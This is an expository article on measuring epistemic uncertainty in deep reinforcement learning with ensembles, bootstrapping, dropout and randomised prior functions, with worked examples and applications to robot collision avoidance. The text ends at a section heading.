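# Ensembles and randomised priors for uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, and their use in robot collision avoidance

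## What a learned controller can be uncertain about

Deep reinforcement learning builds controllers, for robots and vehicles among other things, by training a neural network through trial and error to choose the actions that lead to the most reward. The trained controller outputs an action in every situation, and the action alone does not show whether the situation is unlike any in its training. Ensembles and randomised prior functions are two techniques for detecting such situations. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task. A randomised prior function is a fixed, untrained random network added to each member of the ensemble so that the members differ where data are absent. The spread of the members' predictions for a situation serves as an estimate of what the controller has not learned, and a robot can slow down, steer away or refuse an action when the spread is large.

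### A robot, a goal and a number for each action

A wheeled robot must cross a room to its charging dock without hitting anything. At each moment, the robot's state consists of its position, its speed and what its sensors detect about the obstacles. The robot takes an action, such as braking or turning left. The state then changes, and the robot receives a reward, which is a number the designer has assigned to what just happened. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained a simulated truck to cross an intersection. The truck had to learn how to drive from a reward of 10 for getting across, −10 for a collision, −10 for coming within 2.5 metres of another vehicle lengthwise or 1 metre sideways, and 0 at every other step.

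A policy is the rule by which the controller chooses an action from what it observes. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Hoel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95, so a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the average discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the best policy's Q-values could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

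No table could hold a Q-value for every possible sensor reading, so a neural network stands in for the table. The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the standard recipe. Each piece of experience consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and for each the algorithm computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

This is the gap between the estimate made before acting and a better-informed one made a step later. The later estimate comes from an older, frozen copy of the network, so the target doesn't move at every update. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the square of this gap. The truck's training ran for three million steps. Some robots instead learn a collision predictor, a network that estimates the probability of a collision if the robot carries out a given sequence of actions. The fitting differs in detail, but this network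 too learns only from experience.

### An output for every input

During training, a learned controller encounters some situations often, some rarely and most never. The training distribution is the range of situations it encounters and how often each occurs. A situation outside that range is called out of distribution.

The network itself contains no such boundary. It only multiplies and adds, so it accepts any list of numbers of the right length. If the room-crossing robot's input is pure static, the network still outputs a Q-value for each action, and the policy picks the action with the largest. Training shaped the weights through errors at the states the robot visited, so there is no reason to expect the output to be right anywhere else. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning with prior data, calls a network's predictive behaviour outside its data "undefined",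 although the network still computes a definite value there.

A learned controller may be right in a situation it has not seen, since networks often generalise well to situations somewhat like those they were trained on. But its output does not show whether its guess is right. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) points out that DQN outputs one number per action and no estimate of uncertainty. Policies that output probabilities are no safer, because with the most common kind of network unit they provably give overconfident predictions for extreme states.

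During the truck's training, no crossing car drove faster than 15 metres per second. Hoel and colleagues then raised the cars' top speed step by step to 25 metres per second. They started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden traffic could not explain the results. With no check on uncertainty, collisions rose markedly as the cars got faster. In one episode, a car approached at 23 metres per second, but crossing still had the highest Q-value, so the truck crossed and was hit.

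### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or from what the sensors cannot show, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. A truck at a blind intersection faces this risk when a car may or may not come out from behind a building. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. The truck faces this second risk when it meets a car much faster than any it trained with.

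A coin of unknown bias shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. If every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" seems equally likely at the start, the belief about the bias has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. After n heads and n tails, Bayes' rule reduces this to 1/(4(2n + 3)), which is 0.019 after ten flips and 0.0024 after a hundred, as the belief concentrates around a fair coin. The variance of the next flip, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, stays at 0.25 throughout, so the extra flips do not make the next one easier to predict.

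*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses this coin to warn against confusing two things that are both called distributions. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to output the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. For the coin, the network ends up putting half the weight on 0 and half on 1, and more flips don't change this. The belief about the coin's bias is also a distribution, but it narrows towards one half as flips accumulate, so only the belief reflects how much evidence there has been.

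Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that an agent forced to decide at once may have no use for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The distinction starts to matter when the agent can refuse, delay or gather more information, and a robot with brakes can usually do at least one of these.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap when described by one measurement can become separable when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked like pure chance can be removed. A mirror at a blind corner does this by showing whether a car is coming. Whether more data would reduce uncertainty also depends on which data is collected. A robot that patrols the same three corridors for a year learns nothing about a fourth. *Epistemic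 Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains after any amount of data from the conditions of use, but disappears with a single observation of another kind.

### Why one probability is not enough

A collision predictor might output 0.5 for driving through a narrow gap because the robot has tried a thousand such gaps and hit the side in five hundred, or because it has never seen a gap at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same problem with a coin, whose probability of heads is one half both under complete ignorance of its bias and under certainty that it is fair. Averaging over the possible biases removes the information that distinguishes the two cases.

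So a probability near 0.5 does not show that the model lacks knowledge. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, write that a probability from one trained model cannot, by design, represent epistemic uncertainty, because training has discarded every other model that might have fitted the data. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, write that such a model "pretends full certainty" about its own distribution. Nothing pushes the output towards 0.5 on an unfamiliar input, so it could as easily be 0.02.

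An obvious repair is to give the network a second output for its own expected error. For a true value y, a prediction ŷ and a predicted variance σ², training then minimises

$$\frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 .$$

A large σ² reduces the penalty for a big error, but the logarithmic term increases with σ², so the network learns to predict a high variance where its training errors were large. This is useful, but it only reflects errors on the training data. On an unfamiliar input, the network extrapolates the variance just as it does the prediction, so the variance is no more reliable.

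In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) compared two uncertainty estimates in networks that predict depth from a photograph. They trained the networks on Make3D and tested them on held-out Make3D pictures and on indoor scenes from another dataset. The average learned variance fell slightly, from 0.485 on the Make3D pictures to 0.461 on the indoor scenes. The epistemic estimate, calculated from the spread of repeated predictions with random units switched off, rose from 2.78 to 4.87. It was also higher when training data were scarce, as the definition of epistemic uncertainty requires. With a quarter of the training set, it was 7.73 on the Make3D pictures, while the learned variance hardly changed.

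Their second experiment gave a less clear-cut result. When networks that label each pixel of a road scene were given indoor pictures, the aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, though the epistemic one grew almost ninefold. So a single network's output does sometimes respond to unfamiliar images, but nothing in its training makes it do so.

### Splitting the variance

With several networks there is something to compare. Let five members, trained from different random starting weights or on different resamples of the data, each predict the probability that an action ends in a collision. Write Y for the outcome, 1 for a collision and 0 for none, and Θ for the prediction of a member picked at random. The law of total variance, in the form that Sale and colleagues give for yes-or-no outcomes, is

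$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\Theta(1-\Theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\Theta).$$

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty. It is the average of the members' predicted variances, since an event of probability θ has variance θ(1 − θ). The second term is the variance of the members' predictions around their mean. It measures their disagreement, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

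| Predictions of the five members | Mean | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In both rows the mean is 0.1 and the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so a controller that used only the mean would treat the two actions alike. In the first row every member predicts a variance of 0.09 and they agree exactly, so disagreement adds nothing to the total. In the second row, four members predict no variance and the fifth predicts 0.25, which averages to 0.05. Disagreement adds the other 0.04, because four predictions lie 0.1 below the mean and one lies 0.4 above it, giving an average squared distance of (4 × 0.01 + 0.16)/5 = 0.04. (Many statistics packages divide by four instead of five, and then the two parts no longer add up to the total.) The first action carries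 a known one-in-ten risk. For the second, four networks predict no risk and one predicts a risk of one in two, so a cautious robot might well prefer the first.

The same law applies to Q-values. If each member outputs a mean and a variance for the return, the aleatoric part is the average of the variances and the epistemic part is the variance of the means. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble of this type for a robot moving among pedestrians. If each member outputs only a Q-value, the ensemble gives only the epistemic part.

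Many papers split entropy instead of variance, which matters for rare events like collisions. Suppose two ensemble members predict collision probabilities of 0 and 0.1, and another two predict 0.45 and 0.55. The variance of the predictions is 0.0025 in both cases, but the entropy-based measure of disagreement is about seven times larger for the first pair, because a change from 0 to 0.1 carries more information than a change from 0.45 to 0.55. Both conventions are valid, but a threshold tuned for one can't be reused for the other.

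The two parts are calculated from the members' predictions, which doesn't guarantee that they track chance and ignorance in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found no existing method that cleanly separates the two.

### Three demands on an estimate

People ask for "good uncertainty" as if it were one property, but a robot may need any of three.

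A controller is calibrated on familiar inputs if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the actions given a collision probability of 0.1 should end in a collision. But if 3% of all actions end in a collision, a predictor that always outputs 0.03 is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help with steering. Predicting a full distribution of returns doesn't guarantee calibration. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) compared the return distributions of trained game-playing agents with what happened in the games, and found that between 40% and 95% of their strongest predictions about risk trade-offs were provably false.

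The uncertainty estimate should also rise on unfamiliar inputs. Charpentier and colleagues explicitly require this of epistemic uncertainty, but they also say the controller should keep working in new places that resemble familiar ones. Ideally, the estimate rises when the controller stops generalising, not as soon as the surroundings change. Good calibration on familiar data is little evidence that it will do so. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls such calibration a weak predictor of behaviour once conditions shift.

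The last demand is to rank actions by how far each can be trusted, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough for this. In an unfamiliar corridor, a detector that uses only the camera image gives braking and swerving left the same score, although the result of braking is predictable almost anywhere and the result of swerving is not. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that the ideal score for spotting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common the input is inside and outside the training data, not on how serious a wrong prediction would be. For deciding which predictions to trust, the paper uses regret, the error a model makes beyond that of the best possible predictor. When it compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, some methods ranked at the top by one criterion and at the bottom by another. The comparison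 did not involve robots, but success at flagging unfamiliar images is clearly weak evidence that a method can rank a robot's actions. Even a good ranking is not enough if the robot rejects every action whose uncertainty is above a fixed level, because multiplying every estimate by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but may stop the robot from moving at all.

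## Ensembles, the bootstrap and dropout

Disagreement between networks can measure ignorance only if the networks learn the same task but still differ where the data don't constrain their predictions. Deep ensembles produce these differences mainly through random starting weights, the bootstrap through resampled data, and Monte Carlo dropout by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

### Training a deep ensemble

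*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the procedure that most later work follows. Suppose a network must predict a robot's stopping distance from its speed. The designer makes M copies of the network and gives each its own random starting weights. Each copy then trains on the whole dataset, taking the records in its own random order. The copies exchange nothing, so they can train at the same time on different machines.

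*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies this recipe to networks that stand in for simulations of a car's bumper beam. It uses ten members, with random seeds 0 to 9 setting both the starting weights and the order of the data. For an input x, member m outputs f_m(x), and the ensemble's mean and variance are

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(x) - \mu(x)\right)^2 .$$

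The mean of the members' outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures how much the members disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also had each member predict its own variance, to account for aleatoric uncertainty. On twenty noisy points from a cubic curve, this gave better uncertainty estimates than using only the variance across the outputs of ordinary networks.

### Where the differences come from

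Training penalises each member for its error at every record, so all the members must output roughly the same values there. Nothing forces them to agree between or beyond the records. This happens even with straight lines. Suppose one fitted line predicts a stopping distance 0.1 metres longer than another at 1 metre per second, and 0.1 metres shorter at 2 metres per second. The two lines nearly agree near the data, but at 10 metres per second they differ by 1.7 metres.

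Random starting weights produce such differences because a neural network can usually fit the same data in many ways. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) gives the common explanation, which it calls informal, that training from different starting weights tends to produce different solutions, whose predictions vary more on unseen inputs. This explanation fails when there is only one best solution. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out that in linear regression every member ends at the same line wherever it starts, so the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty is zero, however little data it has.

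The order of the data also affects the trained network, because each update depends on the weights produced by the previous ones. Experimenters usually vary both the order and the starting weights by changing a single random seed, so their separate effects are seldom known.

The bootstrap trains each ensemble member on a different sample of the data. From a dataset of N records, each member receives N drawn at random with replacement. The chance that a given record is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 0.37 for large N, so a member sees about 63% of the distinct records. If the robot has braked on a wet floor only once, about 37% of the members train without that record. Members' predictions therefore vary more when they rest on a few records than when they rest on many. The drawback is that each member has fewer distinct records to learn from.

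### Bootstrapped deep Q-learning

A reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset to resample, because its experience arrives one step at a time. Osband, Blundell and colleagues adapted the bootstrap to this setting in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). Their agent keeps an ensemble of K estimates of the Q-values. When it stores a transition (one piece of experience), it also stores K flags, each set to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Member k trains on the transition only if its flag is 1. Each member computes its training targets from a frozen copy of itself, so it builds up a consistent estimate of long-run reward.

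At the start of an episode, the agent picks one ensemble member at random. At every step until the episode ends, it takes the action with the highest Q-value according to that member. This is a method of exploration, which means choosing what experience to learn from. The standard alternative, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action otherwise.

Osband and colleagues compared the methods on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where a small reward is easy to find, and a much larger reward is at the far right. An agent acting at random rarely reaches the larger reward, because each step left undoes a step right. They give a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the expected time to learn the best policy for any method that doesn't plan its exploration over several steps. For a chain of 30 states, this is more than half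 a million episodes, but each run of the experiment allowed 2,000.

Bootstrapped DQN can find a route that no member has already learned. Suppose the agent has reached state 12 but has never stepped right from there. The members have no data about that action, so their estimates of its value differ, and one may happen to be high. Updates spread this high estimate back to states 11, 10 and so on, until that member's estimates favour moving right even in the starting state. When the agent next draws this member, it walks to state 12 and takes the untried action. If the estimate was too high, the data from this visit correct it.

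Disagreement among the members was not enough to solve long chains. With the same network design, an agent that followed the majority vote failed on them, and so did one that drew a new member at every step. An agent that switches members at each step soon turns back, much like one acting at random. The experiment also shows that an ensemble does not make a controller cautious. The exploring agent uses disagreement to seek out what it doesn't know, whereas a robot avoiding collisions has to treat it as a reason to hold back.

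On 49 Atari video games, bootstrapped DQN with ten members reached human-level scores in about 30% less time on average than ordinary DQN, although their peak scores were roughly similar. To save computation, the members shared their early layers and had separate final layers, or "heads". The value of p made little difference, so Osband and colleagues set it to 1, which gives every transition to every member. The main Atari results therefore don't use the bootstrap. Osband and colleagues suggest that random starts are enough here because each member trains towards its own targets, so small initial differences can grow. In ordinary supervised learning, every member fits the same labels.

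They also proposed using the members' votes to measure uncertainty where carrying out a poorly understood action would be dangerous. In the games, the heads agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones. Votes should therefore be interpreted with care, since members may split between two actions simply because both are equally good. The variance of the Q-values doesn't have this problem.

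### Monte Carlo dropout

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, but dropout can produce a spread of predictions from one. Dropout was originally meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero. All units are normally switched back on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time. The same input goes through the network T times with different units off, and the average of the T outputs is the prediction. The variance of the outputs represents epistemic uncertainty, and Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to it for noise in the data. Kendall and Gal's depth experiment used this epistemic estimate, which rose on indoor scenes.

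Gal and Ghahramani justified the method by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, in which a probability distribution over possible functions narrows as evidence comes in. They tested it on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last measurement, an ordinary network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an implausible prediction, but with a wide spread. The width of the spread depended on the type of unit in the network, and with a different type Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible.

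Osband and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on randomised priors, proved a lemma that challenges the Bayesian reading of dropout. If the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights are fixed, the distribution of dropout predictions is the same for a dataset and for any number of copies of it. This is because training minimises the average loss. Repeating every record 100 times multiplies both the sum of the losses and the number of records by 100, so the average is unchanged for every setting of the weights.

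A small network makes this concrete. It has nine units, each off half the time, and predicts a stopping distance by adding up the weights of the units that are on. The data are four readings: 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 metres. By symmetry all nine units get the same weight w, and the average squared error is

$$(2 - 4.5w)^2 + 2.25w^2 + 0.02 .$$

The first term comes from the average prediction, since 4.5 units are on at a time, the second from the random switching, and the third from the scatter of the readings. The minimum is at w = 0.4, which gives an average prediction of 1.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 100 copies of the readings the formula is identical, and so is the spread. Here is how it compares with two simple ensembles, in which each member predicts the average of the readings it receives:

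| Method | Spread with 4 readings (m) | Spread with the same readings 100 times (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at a fixed rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ensemble trained on resamples | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Ensemble with random starts only | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the dropout spread depends on the size of the network, not the amount of evidence. With 900 units instead of nine, the spread would fall to 0.07, even with only four readings. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and literal copies add no new information. But 400 separate measurements that happened to have these values would add a lot of information, and the spread would still be 0.6.

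The last row of the table shows that an ensemble relying on random starts has the same problem as dropout. Both minimise an average loss, so duplicating the data should not change the ensemble's spread either, if the number of training steps stays the same. Only resampling makes the spread depend on the number of readings.

### Letting the data set the dropout rate

The lemma fixes settings that a Bayesian user of dropout would change. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the penalty on large weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Weakening the penalty alone does not solve the problem, because the nine-unit network has no such penalty, and adding one and then weakening it would only let the weights grow, which widens the spread.

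A better reply is to let the dropout rate change. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the rate must fall as data accumulate. They note that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to explain the data. Their method replaces each unit's on-off switch with a smooth one, so training can adjust the rate along with the weights. The training objective includes a term, divided by the number of records, that pushes the rate towards one half. With 100 copies of the dataset, that push is 100 times weaker, and the lemma no longer applies.

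Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy readings from a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The dropout rates fell towards zero, as they should, but only from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, even with 10,000 readings of such a simple relationship. Osband and colleagues object that tuned dropout has no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference.

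Even with a tuned rate, dropout's predictions still cluster around a single trained network. In 2016, Osband and colleagues fitted twenty noisy points with a gap in the middle. Dropout's average prediction in the gap lay far outside the range of the data, and its spread almost vanished near the data despite the noise. They attributed the first fault to the fact that dropout makes only local changes to one fit, whereas bootstrapped networks are fitted separately. This was a single example with an untuned rate, so it is weak evidence of how often tuned dropout fails. Dropout is still attractive where training several networks is impractical, and some robots have used it together with bootstrapping.

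### Random starts against resampling

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, and recommended training every member on all the data. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured the effect of resampling on eight regression problems, with 100 simulations of each. Resampled ensembles had larger prediction errors on all eight, by 3% on one and by more than 30% on another. But an ensemble with less accurate predictions can still provide better uncertainty estimates.

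Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the disagreement among networks comes from their random seeds and how much from resampling the data. For most of their tasks they made 25 resampled versions of the training data and trained 25 networks on each, differing only in their seeds, so they could separate disagreement among networks that shared a dataset from disagreement between datasets. Seeds contributed more in all four tasks. Resampling contributed 11% as much as seeds for small photographs, 30% for the large ImageNet collection, 37% for news articles and 66% for pictures of skin lesions. The skin task had only 900 training images, so resampling may matter more when data are scarce, but that task also trained only two small layers on top of a ready-made network, which left less for the seeds to vary.

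These results seem to favour relying on random starting weights, since an ordinary ensemble captures most of the disagreement without resampling. However, they apply to test data of the same kind as the training data, and do not show whether random starting weights or resampling contributes more in unfamiliar situations.

Bootstrap resampling can only reuse existing data. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) drew entirely new datasets from an artificial problem. They trained ten networks on each of twenty datasets and compared the total variance with the variance estimated by a ten-member deep ensemble. The ensemble's estimate was too low because it missed the variation between datasets. Bootstrapped ensembles also gave estimates that were too low, although one might expect them to capture this variation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

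Resampling is most useful when some of the data are noisier than the rest. It changes an ensemble member's predictions most where the records conflict, whereas random starts do not make members disagree more about noisy records than about clean ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested resampling in ensembles that already included randomised priors. On an image dataset with clean labels, it added nothing to a well-tuned ensemble. When they mislabelled a quarter of the images in half the classes, mild resampling, which kept each record with a probability of 0.75 or 0.9, clearly helped. The benefit appeared mainly in joint predictions. Scoring these predictions on several inputs together tests whether the ensemble captures which of its errors would occur together. A robot's data are likely to be unevenly noisy too, for instance if its sensors work worse in the dark.

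### How many members are enough

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest five members by default. Whether this is enough depends on what the controller does with the disagreement, because a variance calculated from a few numbers is itself very uncertain. If the members' predictions scatter like draws from a normal distribution, and the calculation divides by M − 1, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)):

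| Members | Relative standard error | Range that holds 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 times the true variance |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 times |
| 32 | 25% | 0.57 to 1.6 times |

Exploration seems to work despite this imprecision, since it only needs at least one member to be optimistic about an untried action. On the Atari game Breakout, a small number of heads gave most of the benefit of bootstrapped DQN. In the 2018 experiments on chains of up to 60 states, larger ensembles did better, but the gains levelled off early. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on four Atari games. Scores mostly kept improving up to 16, though the pattern was less regular on Breakout. However, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration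 in Reinforcement Learning*, cite work suggesting that bootstrapped DQN needs a large ensemble. All of these tests measured how well the agent learned, which is only indirect evidence about the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

Direct tests also disagree about how many members an ensemble needs. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found four members about as good as ten for estimating epistemic uncertainty in medical multiple-choice questions. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) studied models of materials and molecules whose members share everything except the last layer. The measures of uncertainty took 32 members to settle, and on one material the estimates were occasionally miscalibrated even with 64. These measures compare the size of the predicted variance with the actual errors, so they directly penalise the imprecision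 shown in the table. The same imprecision affects a robot that brakes whenever the variance exceeds a fixed threshold. With five members, the estimates for two situations with the same true variance could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

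## Randomised prior functions

A larger ensemble measures the spread of its members' predictions more precisely, but that doesn't help if all the members extrapolate to the same value. Suppose a robot has driven for a month without hitting anything, so its collision predictor has a thousand training records, all labelled "no collision". Each member can fit them by outputting a probability near 0 for every input, including one that shows a wall half a metre ahead. Training each member on a different resample of the data doesn't help, because every label is still "no collision". The members then agree about the wall, so the ensemble appears certain about an input unlike any it was trained on.

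Osband and colleagues brought randomised prior functions to deep reinforcement learning in 2018. They demonstrated this gap with small networks and eleven points on a line, where the target was zero at the first ten points and positive at the last. An ordinary ensemble fitted the points exactly, and its members' predictions had almost no spread anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble's predictions spread out beyond the last point, because some members had trained without the positive target. They had almost no spread before the first point, where the nearby targets were all zero.

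A reinforcement learner is in the same position until it finds its first reward. Q-values of zero everywhere satisfy every update, since a reward of zero plus a discounted future value of zero is zero. If all the ensemble members converge to these values, the agent has no reason to try anything new.

### A frozen random network in every member

The remedy is to add a random function to each member that training can't change:

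$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a).$$

Here f_k is an ordinary trainable network and p_k is the randomised prior function. The prior scale β sets how much p_k contributes. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the belief held before seeing any data, and each p_k acts as one sample from such a prior.

Suppose the ensemble has two members and every target so far is zero. At a familiar state, the prior terms βp_k are 0.7 and −0.4, so the trainable parts f_k learn to output −0.7 and 0.4, and both members predict 0. At an unfamiliar state, the prior terms are −0.5 and 0.9. If the trainable parts still output about −0.7 and 0.4, the members predict about −1.2 and 1.3. To agree there, each f_k would have to cancel its own prior without any training data near that state.

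Osband and colleagues train each member k as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights for f_k.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data for this member, by adding random noise to the targets or by resampling the records.
3. Draw the prior network p_k at random and freeze it.
4. Adjust the weights of f_k by gradient descent until the sum f_k + βp_k fits the perturbed data.
5. Keep the sum, not f_k alone, as the member's prediction.

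For reinforcement learning they put this into bootstrapped DQN. Each new transition has a 50% chance of entering a given member's data. The member then trains to shrink the gap

$$\delta_k = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(f_k^- + \beta p_k\big)(s',a') - \big(f_k + \beta p_k\big)(s,a),$$

where f_k⁻ is the frozen copy of the trainable network that supplies the targets. The same prior appears on both sides, so each member learns a consistent set of long-run values. As before, the agent picks one member per episode and follows it to the end.

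If the network outputs a probability, adding the prior directly to the output could push it below 0 or above 1. In their image classifiers, Dwaracherla and colleagues instead added the prior to the unbounded scores that the network converts into probabilities. A collision predictor could do the same.

### The linear case, worked through

Osband and colleagues proved that this recipe gives the exact Bayesian posterior for linear models with normally distributed noise. A one-dimensional example shows why. The model is y = θx plus noise of variance 1, the prior on the slope θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is a single observation y at x = 1. Bayes' rule adds the precisions (inverse variances) of the prior and the observation, so the posterior precision is 1 + 1 = 2 and the variance is 0.5. The posterior mean is y/2.

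The recipe reaches the same result without using Bayes' rule. Draw a slope θ̃ from the prior, and a noisy target ỹ by adding noise of variance 1 to y. Then fit a correction w, with a penalty on its size, by minimising

$$(\tilde y - \tilde\theta - w)^2 + w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (ỹ − θ̃)/2, so the member's slope is

$$\tilde\theta + w = \frac{\tilde\theta + \tilde y}{2}.$$

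The fitted slope is the average of the prior draw and the noisy target. Over many ensemble members, its mean is y/2 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, matching the posterior from Bayes' rule.

With n observations at x = 1, the same steps give the sum of the prior draw and the n noisy targets, divided by n + 1. The variance is then 1/(n + 1), which is again exact. The formula also shows what happens if the members leave out the random prior or the noise on the targets:

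| What differs between members | Variance with no data | With 1 observation | With 9 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior draw and noisy targets | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prior draw only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Noisy targets only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact Bayesian answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Noisy targets replace the bootstrap here. They provide most of the variance when data are plentiful, but all of it comes from the prior when there are no data.

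A controller mostly needs the estimate for inputs unlike its data, so suppose the model has two inputs and two slopes, and the only observation is at x = (1, 0). The function to minimise is now

$$(\tilde y - \tilde\theta_1 - w_1)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 .$$

The correction w₂ appears only in its own penalty, so the best choice is w₂ = 0, and each member keeps the second slope it drew from the prior. The variance of the members' predictions is 0.5 at (1, 0) but remains at its prior value of 1 at (0, 1). Without the prior draws, the penalty would set the second slope to zero in every member, and they would all predict zero at (0, 1), as in the earlier example of the robot and the wall.

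### Exploration experiments from 2018

Osband and colleagues first tested the method on a harder version of the chain problem. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Which action moves it right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't just learn to repeat one action. Every step right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an unbroken run of N steps right earns the reward of 1. The best policy therefore earns 0.99 per episode, and no other policy earns more than zero. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find the reward, which for N = 60 is more than a billion billion.

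"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared three kinds of bootstrapped DQN, each with 20 members, on problems of size N, from 5 to 60. One had no prior, one had randomised prior functions, and one used weight regularisation, which penalises each member's weights for moving away from their random starting values. All three did much better than ε-greedy exploration, but only the version with prior functions solved the large problems, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Dropout scaled badly, and so did a bonus for rarely visited states, even though the agent had access to the true visit counts.

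The failure of weight regularisation is surprising because, in the linear case, regularising the weights is equivalent to adding a prior function. Osband and colleagues suggest that the equivalence does not hold for deep networks because they have a huge number of weights and few outputs, so a penalty on the weights does little to constrain the predictions. Starting weights also have to make training work well, which limits their use as a prior, and using a separate frozen network removes that conflict.

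The next test was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The agent had to swing the pole up and was rewarded only while the pole was upright, nearly still and close to the centre. It was penalised for moving the cart. Only the version with priors ever earned a positive reward, while ordinary DQN, bootstrapped DQN without priors and a leading method for continuous control never did. The priors also greatly improved performance in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards, though this comparison used only three runs per setting.

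All of these experiments test exploration, not safety. An exploring agent needs only one optimistic ensemble member, but a robot that refuses uncertain actions needs predictions that spread widely at every dangerous unfamiliar state and narrowly at familiar ones. None of the experiments compared the spread with the size of the errors.

### Choosing the prior scale

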